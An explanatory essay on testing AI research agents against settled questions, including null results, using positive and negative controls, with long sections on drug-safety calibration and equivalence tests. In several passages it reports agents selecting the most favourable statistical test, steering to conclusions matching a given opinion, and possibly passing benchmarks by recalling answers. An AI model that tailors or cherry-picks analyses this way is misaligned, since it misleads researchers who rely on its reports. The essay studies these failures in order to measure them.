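# Testing automated research agents on questions whose answers are already settled, including null results

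## What the test is and the ideas it rests on

An automated research agent is an AI system that plans an analysis or experiment, runs it with code or other tools, and reports a conclusion. To test one, an evaluator gives it research questions that strong evidence has already answered, blocks its access to the answers, and counts how often its conclusions match them. Some of the questions concern effects that exist, and the rest concern effects that careful studies looked for and either did not find or found to be too small to matter. Laboratories check their instruments similarly, by running samples of known content alongside unknown ones.

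Researchers test agents on settled questions because new findings are hard to check. Nobody yet knows the answer, so someone who knows the field well has to go through the data, the code and the reasoning. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote papers on questions from unpublished conference submissions, and the researchers who wrote those submissions reviewed the results. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that benchmarks can grade research agents only because a human has already done the work. Without that work, grading falls to AI reviewers, which have known weaknesses, or to human experts, who are always in short supply. The agents' developers also don't always release what others need to check a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found that developers had published code for 83%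 of them, but had published the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

When a question is settled, the grader compares the agent's answer with the answer key. This takes seconds and works equally well across hundreds of questions. The drawback is that the test evaluates the agent but produces no new findings, because the answers are already known.

### From question to verdict

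Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, describe a small example of what a research agent does. They gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, three files from the 2017–2018 round of NHANES, a US health survey, and asked it to analyze vitamin D and depression. They instructed it to join the files by participant, keep the adults with a vitamin D measurement, sum a nine-item questionnaire into a depression score from 0 to 27, and regress that score on vitamin D, adjusting for age, sex, income and several other variables. The agent wrote and ran the code, then reported that the score was 0.045 points lower for every 10 nmol/L more vitamin D in the blood (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower).

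Its verdict, meaning its final answer to the question, was "effect". An agent can also answer "no effect" or "cannot tell". Some evaluators instead ask for a number, which then needs a cut-off. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had an agent answer yes-or-no questions about a dataset on a scale from 0 to 100 and used the midpoint, 50, as the cut-off.

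Every run of this kind involves many choices, including which variables, people, model and test to use. One complete set of these choices is a specification. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, picture it as a path through a series of forks, each with two or more defensible options. Fa and Culjak gave the same vitamin D files to another agent and steered it to a different specification, with no survey weights and little adjustment beyond age and sex. That agent found a change of only +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. This is a null result, a finding that an expected effect did not appear.

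In the units of the earlier estimate, this interval runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher per 10 nmol/L, which just includes the 0.045-point drop that the weighted analysis found. The unweighted analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the association, and its null result doesn't show that the association is absent. But 0.05 points is very little on a scale that goes up to 27. Someone who had decided beforehand that anything under, say, 0.1 points per 10 nmol/L is too small to matter could take both analyses as evidence that there is no meaningful effect.

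That threshold is the smallest effect of interest, and until somebody sets it the verdict "no effect" has no definite meaning. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, tell epidemiologists to write down in advance what they will count as a null result, and the same advice suits anyone who grades an agent. (Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is reliably smaller than the threshold, make this formal.)

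Reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data, and it is a much weaker check than replication, which tests the claim on new data. Gao and Xiao's agents reproduced the original estimates of all ten studies they were given from a management journal. Yet for two of the ten, the published conclusion was not statistically significant under any specification the agents had rated valid.

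### Positive and negative controls

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) gives a laboratory example. Researchers want compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them more resistant to antibiotics. They put candidate compounds into some of the small wells on a plate. Other wells, the positive control, get an antibiotic that reliably stops biofilm altogether. If biofilm grows there anyway, the experiment cannot show inhibition even when it happens. A third set of wells, the negative control, gets no compound. If no biofilm grows in them, its absence under a candidate compound is not evidence that the compound works.

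Negative controls exposed a fault in the first COVID-19 test kit from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency began sending the kits to state laboratories on 5 February 2020, and within days several laboratories reported signals from wells with no virus in them. *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus* (Lee, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), the agency's own investigation, tested the kit on plates that held mostly water. One of the kit's three viral targets, N3, gave a false signal in 97% of the water wells because two of the kit's own ingredients stuck to each other and set off the reaction. A positive control could not have exposed this fault, because a kit that gives a signal for water will also give one for the virus.

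Ingredients left over from the kit's earlier validation gave false signals for N3 in only 0.5 to 2% of wells. A clean control on one batch did not guarantee that the next batch would be clean. Agents can also change between runs. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, reran two commercial agents under their original instructions before comparing them with runs under new instructions, because the developer supplied the models under undated names and might have changed them since the first runs.

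For a research agent, questions take the place of wells. A positive control is a question where the effect exists, and a negative control is a question where it is absent or negligible. The verdicts fall like this:

| Agent's verdict | Positive control: the effect exists | Negative control: the effect is absent or negligible |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Detection | False positive |
| No effect | Missed effect | Correct null |

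Two rates summarise the table. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of positive controls on which the agent reports the effect. The false positive rate is the share of negative controls on which the agent reports an effect. A "cannot tell" answer doesn't count as reporting an effect, but the question stays in the total, so an agent that always answers "cannot tell" scores zero on both rates.

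Neither rate means much alone. An agent can pass every positive control by always reporting an effect, or every negative control by never reporting one. Combining the results into one accuracy figure doesn't solve this. With 50 positive and 50 negative controls, either strategy scores 50%, and with 80 positive and 20 negative controls, always reporting an effect scores 80%.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, show how the two rates combine. They start from Bayes's theorem. The odds that a finding is true, once a convincing result is in hand, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio:

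Pr(convincing result | effect real) ÷ Pr(convincing result | no effect)

If "convincing result" means that the agent reports an effect, this is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. Their illustration comes from attempts to reconstruct, from brain activity, the picture a person was looking at. Suppose the judge asks whether the reconstruction looks realistic. Modern image generators make nearly everything look realistic, so genuine reconstructions might pass 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, a ratio of about 1.06. The pass is worth almost nothing. Now suppose the judge must use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates. Genuine reconstructions might succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, and the ratio is 90. These are made-up numbers, but the point about where the evidence sits is sound. Once an agent detects most real effects, nearly all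 the remaining room for improvement is in the false positive rate, and only negative controls measure that. (The false discovery rate, the share of an agent's reported effects that are not real, depends on the prior odds as well.)

### Why agents need negative controls in particular

Human researchers produce false positives too, so the case for testing agents this way needs a more specific reason. Part of the reason is that agents make it inexpensive to run many analyses. Kamitani and Shirakawa work out what happens when an analyst tries several and reports the best. If an analysis gives a convincing result 90% of the time when the effect is real and 2% of the time when it is not, the ratio is 45. With 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one convincing result when there is no effect is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the ratio falls to roughly 2.7. At about 35 tries, that chance passes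 50%. Specifications run on one dataset overlap a good deal, so 20 of them count as fewer than 20 independent tries, but running more of them still raises the chance of a false positive.

Twenty tries at an analysis used to take a lot of work, but agents can now make many more quickly and cheaply. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 specifications and report one, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents on six questions about stock-market data, which cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The human study they modelled this on used 343 researchers and about 27 person-years. Agents can also select results without being asked. Rewolinski and colleagues saw agents rely on whichever statistical test was most favourable.

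Reading the final report does not reliably catch this. Miao and colleagues gave their agents opposite opinions on disputed questions, such as whether immigration lowers support for the welfare state, and the agents reached divergent and often opposite conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training read 40 of them, three reviewers to a report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the reports. Each analysis was defensible on its own, but the problem was how the agent had chosen it, which the reviewers could not see. A negative control avoids this problem because it measures how often the whole procedure, including the search for and choice of an analysis, reports an effect when there is none. The agent must therefore have the same freedom on the control as on a real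 question. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that a control covering only part of the procedure will make the false positive rate look lower than it is.

The other reason for these tests is that models learn from published science, which heavily favors positive findings. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social-science experiments in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results. It also notes that about 36% of 100 psychology studies held up on replication, while the literature, by a rough estimate, presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful. A language model trained on that literature, or searching it, gets an overly optimistic picture of how often hypotheses succeed.

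There is only indirect evidence on whether this makes an agent answer "effect" too often. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 language models propose hypotheses for puzzles from real papers. Human authors predicted no effect in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, no model did. The study looked at which hypotheses models propose, and an agent with data to analyze might behave better. Negative controls can test this, but only if the agent works out the answer. Contamination, where the agent already knows the answer from training or the web, would invalidate the test.

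### Claims that outrun their verification

Fa and Culjak argue that as analysis takes less effort, agents can produce publishable claims faster than experiments and replications can check them. In their view, an agent that writes software gets a quick and fairly strict check on each attempt, because a faulty program can crash or fail its tests. Each round therefore rules out some wrong programs. An agent that analyses existing data gets no such check. It can repeatedly change the sample, the model or the outcome measure, but it makes no new measurements, so further rounds tend to add plausible explanations without eliminating any. Fa and Culjak want such claims treated as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, and they want every claim to come with a serious attempt to refute it.

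Fa and Culjak's own demonstration supports this less well than they suggest. The prompts asked the vitamin D agents for opposite conclusions and largely dictated the specification that would lead to each, and the two estimates are compatible anyway, as their intervals show. The experiment by Miao and colleagues is better evidence, since those agents got only a paragraph of opinion and an instruction to be rigorous. Fa and Culjak also raise the obvious reply that if analysis takes almost no effort, so does refutation. They point to POPPER, an agent system that designs a sequence of attempts to falsify a hypothesis while limiting its error rate. It did about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But POPPER also works on existing databases, so it cannot supply the missing measurements.

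Waiting for an experiment on every claim would leave most of what agents produce unverified for a long time. Known error rates would at least help in deciding which claims to follow up first. If one agent reports an effect on 2% of negative controls and another does so on 40%, an effect reported by the first deserves more attention. This comparison depends heavily on both agents detecting real effects about equally well and on the rates holding up on questions nobody has answered. Can the two kinds of control together show whether an agent's findings deserve belief?

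## A precedent: testing drug-safety methods on known answers

Drug-safety researchers had the same doubt about their statistical methods long before research agents existed. Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so much of the evidence comes from insurance claims and medical records. Because doctors decide who gets a drug, these data can show false associations. Proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid, can appear to cause bleeding in the gut because doctors prescribe them for symptoms that may be early signs of bleeding. Statisticians have many ways to correct for this, but on a new question they cannot tell whether the correction worked.

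The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a US research programme that drug companies helped to fund, therefore ran the methods on drugs whose effects were already known. Its successor, Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), has continued the work.

### The OMOP reference set

*A Systematic Statistical Approach to Evaluating Evidence from Observational Studies* (Madigan, Stang and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 399 drug-outcome pairs. Of these, 165 were positive controls, where the drug raises the risk of the outcome, and 234 were negative controls. The outcomes were acute kidney injury, acute liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper gut.

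For a positive control, the drug's US label had to warn of the outcome, a reference book on drug-induced disease had to name the drug as a cause, and no adequately powered study could contradict them. For a negative control, the label did not mention the outcome anywhere, the book did not name the drug as a cause, and no adequately powered study pointed to harm. A negative control could therefore qualify because nobody had reported an effect, which is weaker evidence than a careful study that ruled one out.

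The researchers ran seven methods, in about 1,300 combinations of settings, on five databases covering between 1.2 million and 46.5 million people. In each database they dropped any pair with too little data to detect a relative risk of 1.25, because a method could otherwise have passed negative controls merely for lack of data. Relative risk is the risk of the outcome with the drug divided by the risk without it, so 1 means no effect.

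They first measured how well each method's estimates separated the two kinds of control. Their score, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive control gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best analysis for each of the 20 combinations of database and outcome scored between 0.76 and 1.00. All 20 used self-controlled designs, which compare a patient's time on the drug with the same patient's time off it. A method that did well under some settings often did no better than guessing under other settings.

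The methods were much worse at judging whether a drug had an effect than at ranking drugs by risk. A 95% confidence interval should include "no effect" for 95% of negative controls, but no method came close on average. The best, the self-controlled case series, averaged 76%, a false positive rate of 24% instead of the expected 5%. Five of the seven methods were below 50%. One of those five, the self-controlled cohort, had been the best at separating harmful drugs from harmless ones in 15 of the 20 combinations, but it tended to overestimate the risk of both.

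Madigan and colleagues note that the methods never had access to the answers, so the score of any single analysis is not inflated the way a model's would be if it were tested on its own training data. But the researchers picked the best of many analyses using the same pairs they had scored them on, which makes the top scores somewhat too high. OHDSI's *MethodEvaluation* (2023), a software package that contains several of these reference sets, includes a separate set of 76 negative controls for use during method development, so that developers can leave the main benchmark untouched until the final evaluation.

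### False positives in standard studies

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, measured the false positive rates of three study designs taken from published drug-safety papers. A cohort study, which compares people who took a drug with similar people who did not, had linked the tuberculosis drug isoniazid to liver injury. A case-control study, which compares past drug use in people who had an outcome and people who did not, had linked a group of antidepressants to bleeding in the upper gut, as had a self-controlled case series. The team repeated all three studies on other databases, using sertraline as the antidepressant, and got similar results. They then ran the same designs on drugs they believed did not cause the outcome.

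| Design | Negative controls with p < 0.05 | Average error (log scale) | Spread of error (standard deviation) | p < 0.05 after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort | 17 of 34 | −0.05 | 0.54 | 2 of 34 |
| Case-control | 33 of 46 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 5 of 46 |
| Self-controlled case series | 33 of 46 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 3 of 46 |

By chance alone, about two negative controls per design should have reached p < 0.05. Instead, half of the controls did in the cohort study and 72% did in each of the other two. Schuemie and colleagues considered the original papers excellent, so careless design is not the explanation. An ordinary p-value allows only for random error, which shrinks as the database grows while bias stays the same size. In a database of millions, even a small bias can therefore look highly significant.

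### Empirical calibration

Their remedy, empirical calibration, uses the errors on the negative controls to judge the new result. It has three steps.

1. Run the study design on every negative control. Each run gives the logarithm of the relative risk, *y*ᵢ, and its standard error, *s*ᵢ. The true value is 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so anything else is error.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the part of the error that chance does not explain. The model is *y*ᵢ ~ N(*μ*, *σ*² + *s*ᵢ²), where *μ* is the average bias and *σ* is how much the bias varies from one control to another.
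3. Compare the new estimate *y*, with standard error *s*, to this fitted distribution instead of to zero:

z = (*y* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + *s*²)

The calibrated p-value is the chance of a z at least this far from 0, in either direction.

Suppose a study finds a relative risk of 1.5, which has a logarithm of 0.405, with a standard error of 0.15. The usual calculation gives z = 0.405/0.15 = 2.70 and p of about 0.007, which most journals would accept as strong evidence. Now suppose the negative controls show an average bias of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The calibrated z is (0.405 − 0.1)/√(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.305/0.25 = 1.22. This gives p of about 0.22, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a result at least this extreme about one time in five.

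More data would help only a little. Even if the standard error fell to zero, the relative risk would have to exceed about 1.64 to reach p < 0.05, because *σ* does not shrink as the sample grows.

In the case-control study, sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2 (for rare outcomes, nearly the same as a relative risk) and a p-value below 0.001. But the negative controls in that study had an average odds ratio of about 2.5, and sertraline's calibrated p-value was 0.71. Isoniazid had an odds ratio of 4.0 in a study whose average bias was close to zero, and its p-value was still 0.01 after calibration. The case-control study was too biased to show whether sertraline causes bleeding, so the calibrated result doesn't rule out that risk.

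To check the procedure, the team calibrated each negative control against a distribution fitted to all the others. The last column of the table shows the result, five of 46 (11%). This is about twice the target, but with so few controls the difference could easily be chance.

Schuemie and colleagues also estimated how calibration would affect the published literature. Of the effect estimates they extracted from the abstracts of 4,970 papers, 82% were statistically significant. If bias in those studies averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, calibration would leave only 38% significant, so at least 54% of the significant findings would no longer be significant. The amount of bias is an assumption, since nobody ran negative controls for all those papers, but the assumed standard deviation is smaller than any of the three in the table.

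Calibration makes studies miss more real effects. In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016), Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues compared gut bleeding in users of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, without adjusting for differences between the patients. The results for the negative controls varied so much that, after calibration, no relative risk between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant, however large the sample. When they matched similar patients, most of the bias disappeared and calibration changed little. It is therefore better to reduce the bias in the study itself, and researchers can use negative controls to check whether they have done so.

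### Positive controls made from negative ones

Negative controls measure a method's error only where the true relative risk is 1. To measure the error at a relative risk of 2, researchers need drugs whose true relative risk is 2, but nobody knows the size of a real side effect that precisely. Doctors who know about a side effect may also monitor patients closely or avoid giving the drug to people at risk, which makes the drug look less harmful in the records than it is.

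OHDSI avoids both problems by adding an effect of known size to a negative control. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, illustrate this with two blood thinners, dabigatran and warfarin, neither of which causes ingrowing nails. Adding enough simulated cases to double the number of ingrowing nails among dabigatran users raises the relative risk from 1 to 2. A model predicts each patient's risk from their medical record, so that the simulated cases, like real ones, occur mostly in higher-risk patients. Each negative control can yield three positive controls, with relative risks of 1.5, 2 and 4. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018) used this method to create 156 positive controls from 52 negative ones for a comparison of depression treatments.

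With both negative and positive controls, researchers can calibrate confidence intervals as well as p-values. In the 2018 paper's version of the antidepressant case-control study, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 30% of the negative controls and 6% of the positive controls with a relative risk of 4. After calibration, the figures were 96% and 91%.

The same paper examined two published studies that disagreed on whether dabigatran causes more gut bleeding than warfarin. One implied a relative risk of 0.46 and the other reported 1.28. Calibration greatly widened the first study's interval, because that study had not adjusted for differences between patients, but barely changed the second's. This gave readers a measured reason to prefer the second study.

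Synthetic positive controls probably make a method look slightly better than it is. The simulated cases follow only the risk factors in the database, so unlike real cases, they do not reproduce bias from anything the records omit, such as smoking in many insurance databases.

OHDSI later built a larger benchmark from 200 negative controls and positive controls generated from them. It used the benchmark to test five common study designs on four databases. Most fell short of their stated confidence levels. Schuemie, who led the work, said in OHDSI's summary that assuming a design will give the right answer is "little more than wishful thinking". Calibration has since become part of ordinary studies. *Glucagon‐Like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists and Chronic Lower Respiratory Disease* (2025), on a class of diabetes drugs, used up to 60 negative controls for each comparison.

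### Wrong controls and unfamiliar questions

Some negative controls may be wrong, since a drug can have a side effect that nobody has noticed. In their 2014 paper, Schuemie and colleagues argued that a few mistakes would hardly change the fitted distribution and that a large number was implausible. In *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues fit two normal distributions, one to a majority of valid controls and one to a minority of invalid ones, and calibrate against the first. In simulations where 70 to 90% of the controls were valid, this kept the false positive rate near 5% in most scenarios, while the standard method often failed to do so. They also suggest that researchers choose the controls again if the estimated share of valid ones is low.

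The simulated controls fell into two groups, as the model assumes, but real ones may not. Zhang and colleagues also count a control as invalid if unusually strong bias throws off its estimate, even when the drug truly has no effect. But the estimate for the new question might be strongly biased too. For this reason, Schuemie and colleagues had kept six drugs for ulcers or anaemia, conditions closely tied to gut bleeding, in their case-control set. Without those six, the average error fell from 0.90 to 0.76, so discarding such controls can make a method look better than it is.

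The more fundamental objection is that a new question may not resemble the controls at all, as Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016). Doctors prescribe a newly approved drug differently from one that has been on sale for years, so the biases may differ. In one of their simulations, the negative controls had an average odds ratio of 3 while the new question had almost no bias, and calibration failed.

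Schuemie and colleagues answered that no sensible researcher would carry on after seeing such controls. Real controls vary much more, they said, so their range is more likely to cover the new question. They also noted that in the leave-one-out checks, very different controls calibrated one another well, but conceded that they had no evidence that this holds for questions outside the set. If it doesn't, they expected calibration to err towards caution. This is true if the new question is less biased than the controls, but if it is more biased, the calibrated p-value will be too small.

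The choice of controls can make the assumption more or less plausible. The 2014 paper gives an example from nutrition research. In a study of whether one food causes a disease, other foods make good negative controls because people's habits and health influence how much of each food they eat. The last digit of a postcode has no effect on disease either, but it would be a poor control because it has no bias, so any method would pass.

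### From fixed methods to agents

Much of this carries over to research agents. An evaluator can choose negative controls that are open to the same errors as the real questions, drop controls with too little data, and hold some back until the agent is final. If the agent reports an estimate and a standard error, the evaluator can calibrate new results in the same way. But an agent may choose a different specification for each question, so its errors come from a mixture of analyses, and describing them probably takes more controls. The evaluator can be even less sure than with a fixed method that the agent's errors on the controls resemble its errors on open questions.

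An agent built on a language model could score well on all 399 pairs without analysing any data. It may well have learned from the drug labels and reference books that OMOP used to choose its controls, and the answer key is in a public software package. A fixed method such as a case-control analysis doesn't have this problem, because it treats a drug's name as an arbitrary label and gives the same result if someone changes it.

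An agent can recognise a control even if it doesn't remember the particular answer. Ingrowing nails work well for testing a fixed method, which applies the same analysis however implausible the effect is. But an agent could guess that no antidepressant causes ingrowing nails and answer "no effect" without opening the files. To test the agent's analysis, an evaluator needs negative controls where an effect would have been believable.

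## Deciding that a question is settled

A plausible effect is harder to rule out than an absurd one, so an evaluator needs strong evidence against it before marking an agent wrong for reporting it. Mistakes in the answer key distort the score. If five of 100 negative controls are real effects, an agent that makes no errors will still have a measured false positive rate of 5%, and will look worse than an agent that misses all five.

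### Effects that exist

A significant result in a good journal is not enough to settle a question. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect an effect of the original size, yet the new result was significant and followed the original pattern for only 49% of the papers. For about 10%, it was significant with an opposing pattern. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications, equivalent to a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.52 and 0.20.

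Part of the explanation is that journals mostly publish significant results. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used a language model to code about 100,000 political science articles. Of the articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract and fewer than 2% reported only null results there. If statistical power averages 25% and three-quarters of the tested hypotheses are true, about 80% of tests should be non-significant. On assumptions like these, the team estimates that significant results are at least ten times as likely as null results to be published.

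Pooling the published studies does not undo this selection, because an average of inflated estimates is also inflated. One example is ego depletion, the idea that exerting willpower uses it up. According to Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), a simple meta-analysis put the effect at 0.6 standard deviations, while bias-corrected analysis and credible replications suggest less than 0.1. A test that treated 0.6 as the settled answer would penalise agents that correctly reported an effect near zero.

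Statistical corrections for selective publication often disagree with one another. It is safer to take the estimate from studies that would have been published whatever they found, such as preregistered replications in which many laboratories follow one protocol. Evaluators should leave the original study out of the pooled estimate. The replication project's 13 definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, and the highest rate came from pooling each replication with the original result for which the study had been selected.

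A reasonable minimum for a positive control is two replications by independent teams, a pooled estimate clearly larger than the smallest effect of interest, and no strong sign of selective publication. One such sign is that small studies report much larger effects than big ones.

### Why "not significant" is not "absent"

A small or noisy study, like the unweighted vitamin D analysis, usually gives a non-significant result whether or not the effect exists. Even a study with 80% power misses a real effect one time in five.

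Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76 to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding misinterpreted it as showing no effect. An evaluator who collects null results by searching for papers that say "no effect" will mostly find papers that make this mistake.

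A study can show that an effect is below the smallest effect of interest, but not that it is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* (2018) gives an example from medicine, where patients with lower back pain mark their pain on a 100 mm scale. They say they feel slightly better, instead of the same, once the difference reaches roughly 9 mm. A treatment that reliably changes the score by less than that has no effect that matters to the patient.

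### The equivalence test

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests. The smallest effect of interest, Δ, sets a margin on each side of zero. One test checks whether the data rule out effects of Δ or more, and the other checks whether they rule out effects of −Δ or less. For an estimate *d* with standard error *s*, and a reasonably large sample, the two statistics are

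z₁ = (*d* − Δ) / *s*  and  z₂ = (*d* + Δ) / *s*

If z₁ is below −1.645 and z₂ is above 1.645, both tests are significant at the 5% level and the effect counts as absent or negligible. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, *d* ± 1.645*s*, lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.10 and a study estimates an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. The two one-sided test statistics are −2.67 and 4.00, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, and the study shows equivalence. If a second study has the same estimate but a standard error of 0.10, the statistics are −0.80 and 1.20, and the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.18. The second study leaves the question open, since the true effect could be zero or 0.15. An ordinary significance test gives p = 0.50 for the first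 study and p = 0.84 for the second, so anyone who treats a high p-value as evidence of no effect will put more trust in the less precise study.

With the same margin, results can fall out in five ways:

| Estimate (standard error) | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (0.03) | −0.03 to 0.07 | No | Absent or negligible |
| 0.02 (0.10) | −0.14 to 0.18 | No | Nothing |
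| 0.05 (0.01) | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Real but negligible |
| 0.12 (0.05) | 0.04 to 0.20 | Yes | Real, but perhaps negligible |
| 0.30 (0.05) | 0.22 to 0.38 | Yes | Large enough to matter |

The last row can supply a positive control, and the first row can supply a negative control. The third row can supply a negative control only if the task description includes the margin, because otherwise an agent that reports a real effect of 0.05 would be correct.

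Many published null results fail an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen margin. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated laboratory experiments, counted a null result as replicated if both the original and the repeat were non-significant. By that standard, 11 of 15 replicated, including one with a sample size of three in each experiment. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) applied equivalence tests to the same 15 results with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations. Only four passed in both experiments, and three of those came from a single pair of studies with samples of 514 and 1,153. For 11 to pass, the margin would have had to be more than two standard deviations.

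The record in economics is little better. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reanalysed the estimates behind 135 null claims in five leading journals, and between 36 and 63% of them failed equivalence tests with lenient margins. The median researcher in an accompanying survey considered a failure rate of 11 to 13% acceptable. Briggs and colleagues found that only 0.42% of statistical abstracts in political science, about 170 articles, claimed to rule out a meaningful effect, so evaluators will usually have to run the test themselves. The test requires only a published estimate and its standard error.

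### Choosing the margin

In *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018), Campbell and Gustafson warn that an equivalence margin that is too small leaves the test with little power and one that is too large makes the result meaningless. They add that nobody is sure how much bias comes from setting the margin after seeing the data. This is a problem for anyone who builds an answer key from published studies, because the data are always available before they set the margin.

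The evaluator can at least set the margin before looking up the estimates. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or stakeholders for the smallest effect they would care about. Pawel and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other margins. A question that passes at 0.10 but fails at 0.08 is probably not settled enough to use. Researchers who have no better basis for choosing a margin tend to use a conventional one. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, used 0.10 for this reason.

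Lakens suggests another fallback, which is to use the smallest effect the researcher has the resources to detect. This makes sense for planning a study but not for an answer key, because the studies with the fewest resources would get the widest margins. Lakens also objects to demanding a margin as narrow as 0.10 from every replication, since a two-group comparison then needs 1,713 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero, compared with 429 at a margin of 0.20. Sample size is a fair objection to imposing the narrow margin on working scientists. An evaluator who only has to find existing studies can be stricter, although most of the null results will then come from very large trials, multi-laboratory projects and meta-analyses.

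### Four results that people call null

A precise estimate close to zero makes a good negative control, but only for what the study measured. Lakens points out that a different treatment or outcome measure might still show an effect, and that a confounder can cancel out a real effect. The agent's question should therefore specify the same treatment, outcome and population as the evidence.

An underpowered study is no use as a negative control, because the effect may well exist. An evaluator can still use its data to test whether an agent answers "cannot tell" when it should, but has to score that test separately.

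Failed replications are harder to classify, because the replication may have been badly designed or may have differed from the original in a way that mattered. One example from the replication project is a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice would test a slightly different claim.

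Replicators also often test for something easier to show than absence. Under the "small telescopes" approach, they test whether the effect is smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, about a replication of a brain-stimulation study, explains that passing this test makes the original evidence unconvincing but doesn't show that the effect is absent. Lakens gives the example of a replication testing the claim that exposure to organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The original study had 21 people per group and the replication had about 90, enough to reject effects above 0.384 points on a seven-point scale. But the replication's 90% interval extends more than 0.2 standard deviations on both sides of zero, so it is inconclusive with a margin of 0.10. A failed replication can supply a negative control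 only if its estimate passes the equivalence test and the question stays close to what the replicators did.

In the fourth case, opposite effects average to zero. If a teaching method raises scores by 0.3 in half of schools and lowers them by 0.3 in the rest, a large enough study will find a precise average near zero. An agent that splits the schools correctly and reports two effects deserves credit, but its report would be scored as a false positive against the answer key. Evaluators can look for this by checking how much the true effect varies between sites. If the effect averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.15, about half of sites have an effect larger than 0.10 in either direction. Evaluators should exclude such a question unless it is only about the average.

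### What the data can show

An agent usually sees one dataset, not the whole literature, and the two can support different conclusions. Suppose an effect of 0.20 standard deviations is settled and the agent receives a study with 50 people per group. The standard error is about 0.20, so a correct analysis would find a significant effect only about 17% of the time. "Cannot tell" is usually the correct reading of such data, but scoring the agent against the settled answer would count it as a missed effect.

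Even when it is settled that a drug doesn't cause an outcome, the two can still be associated in the data. Acid-reducing drugs, for example, don't cause bleeding but are associated with it in medical records, so an agent that reports the association has described the records accurately. The question must therefore specify whether it is about cause or association, and the answer key needs to include both the causal effect and the association in the data.

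| In the world | In the data | Best verdict | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Precise enough to show it | Effect | Positive control |
| Effect | Too imprecise | Cannot tell | Leave out of the detection rate |
| No effect | Precise enough to rule out the margin | No effect | Negative control |
| No effect | Too imprecise | Cannot tell | Leave out, since weak data make false positives easy to avoid |
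| No effect | False association that a good analysis removes | No effect | Demanding negative control |
| No effect | False association that no analysis of the data can remove | Cannot tell | Keep some, since open questions have this problem too |

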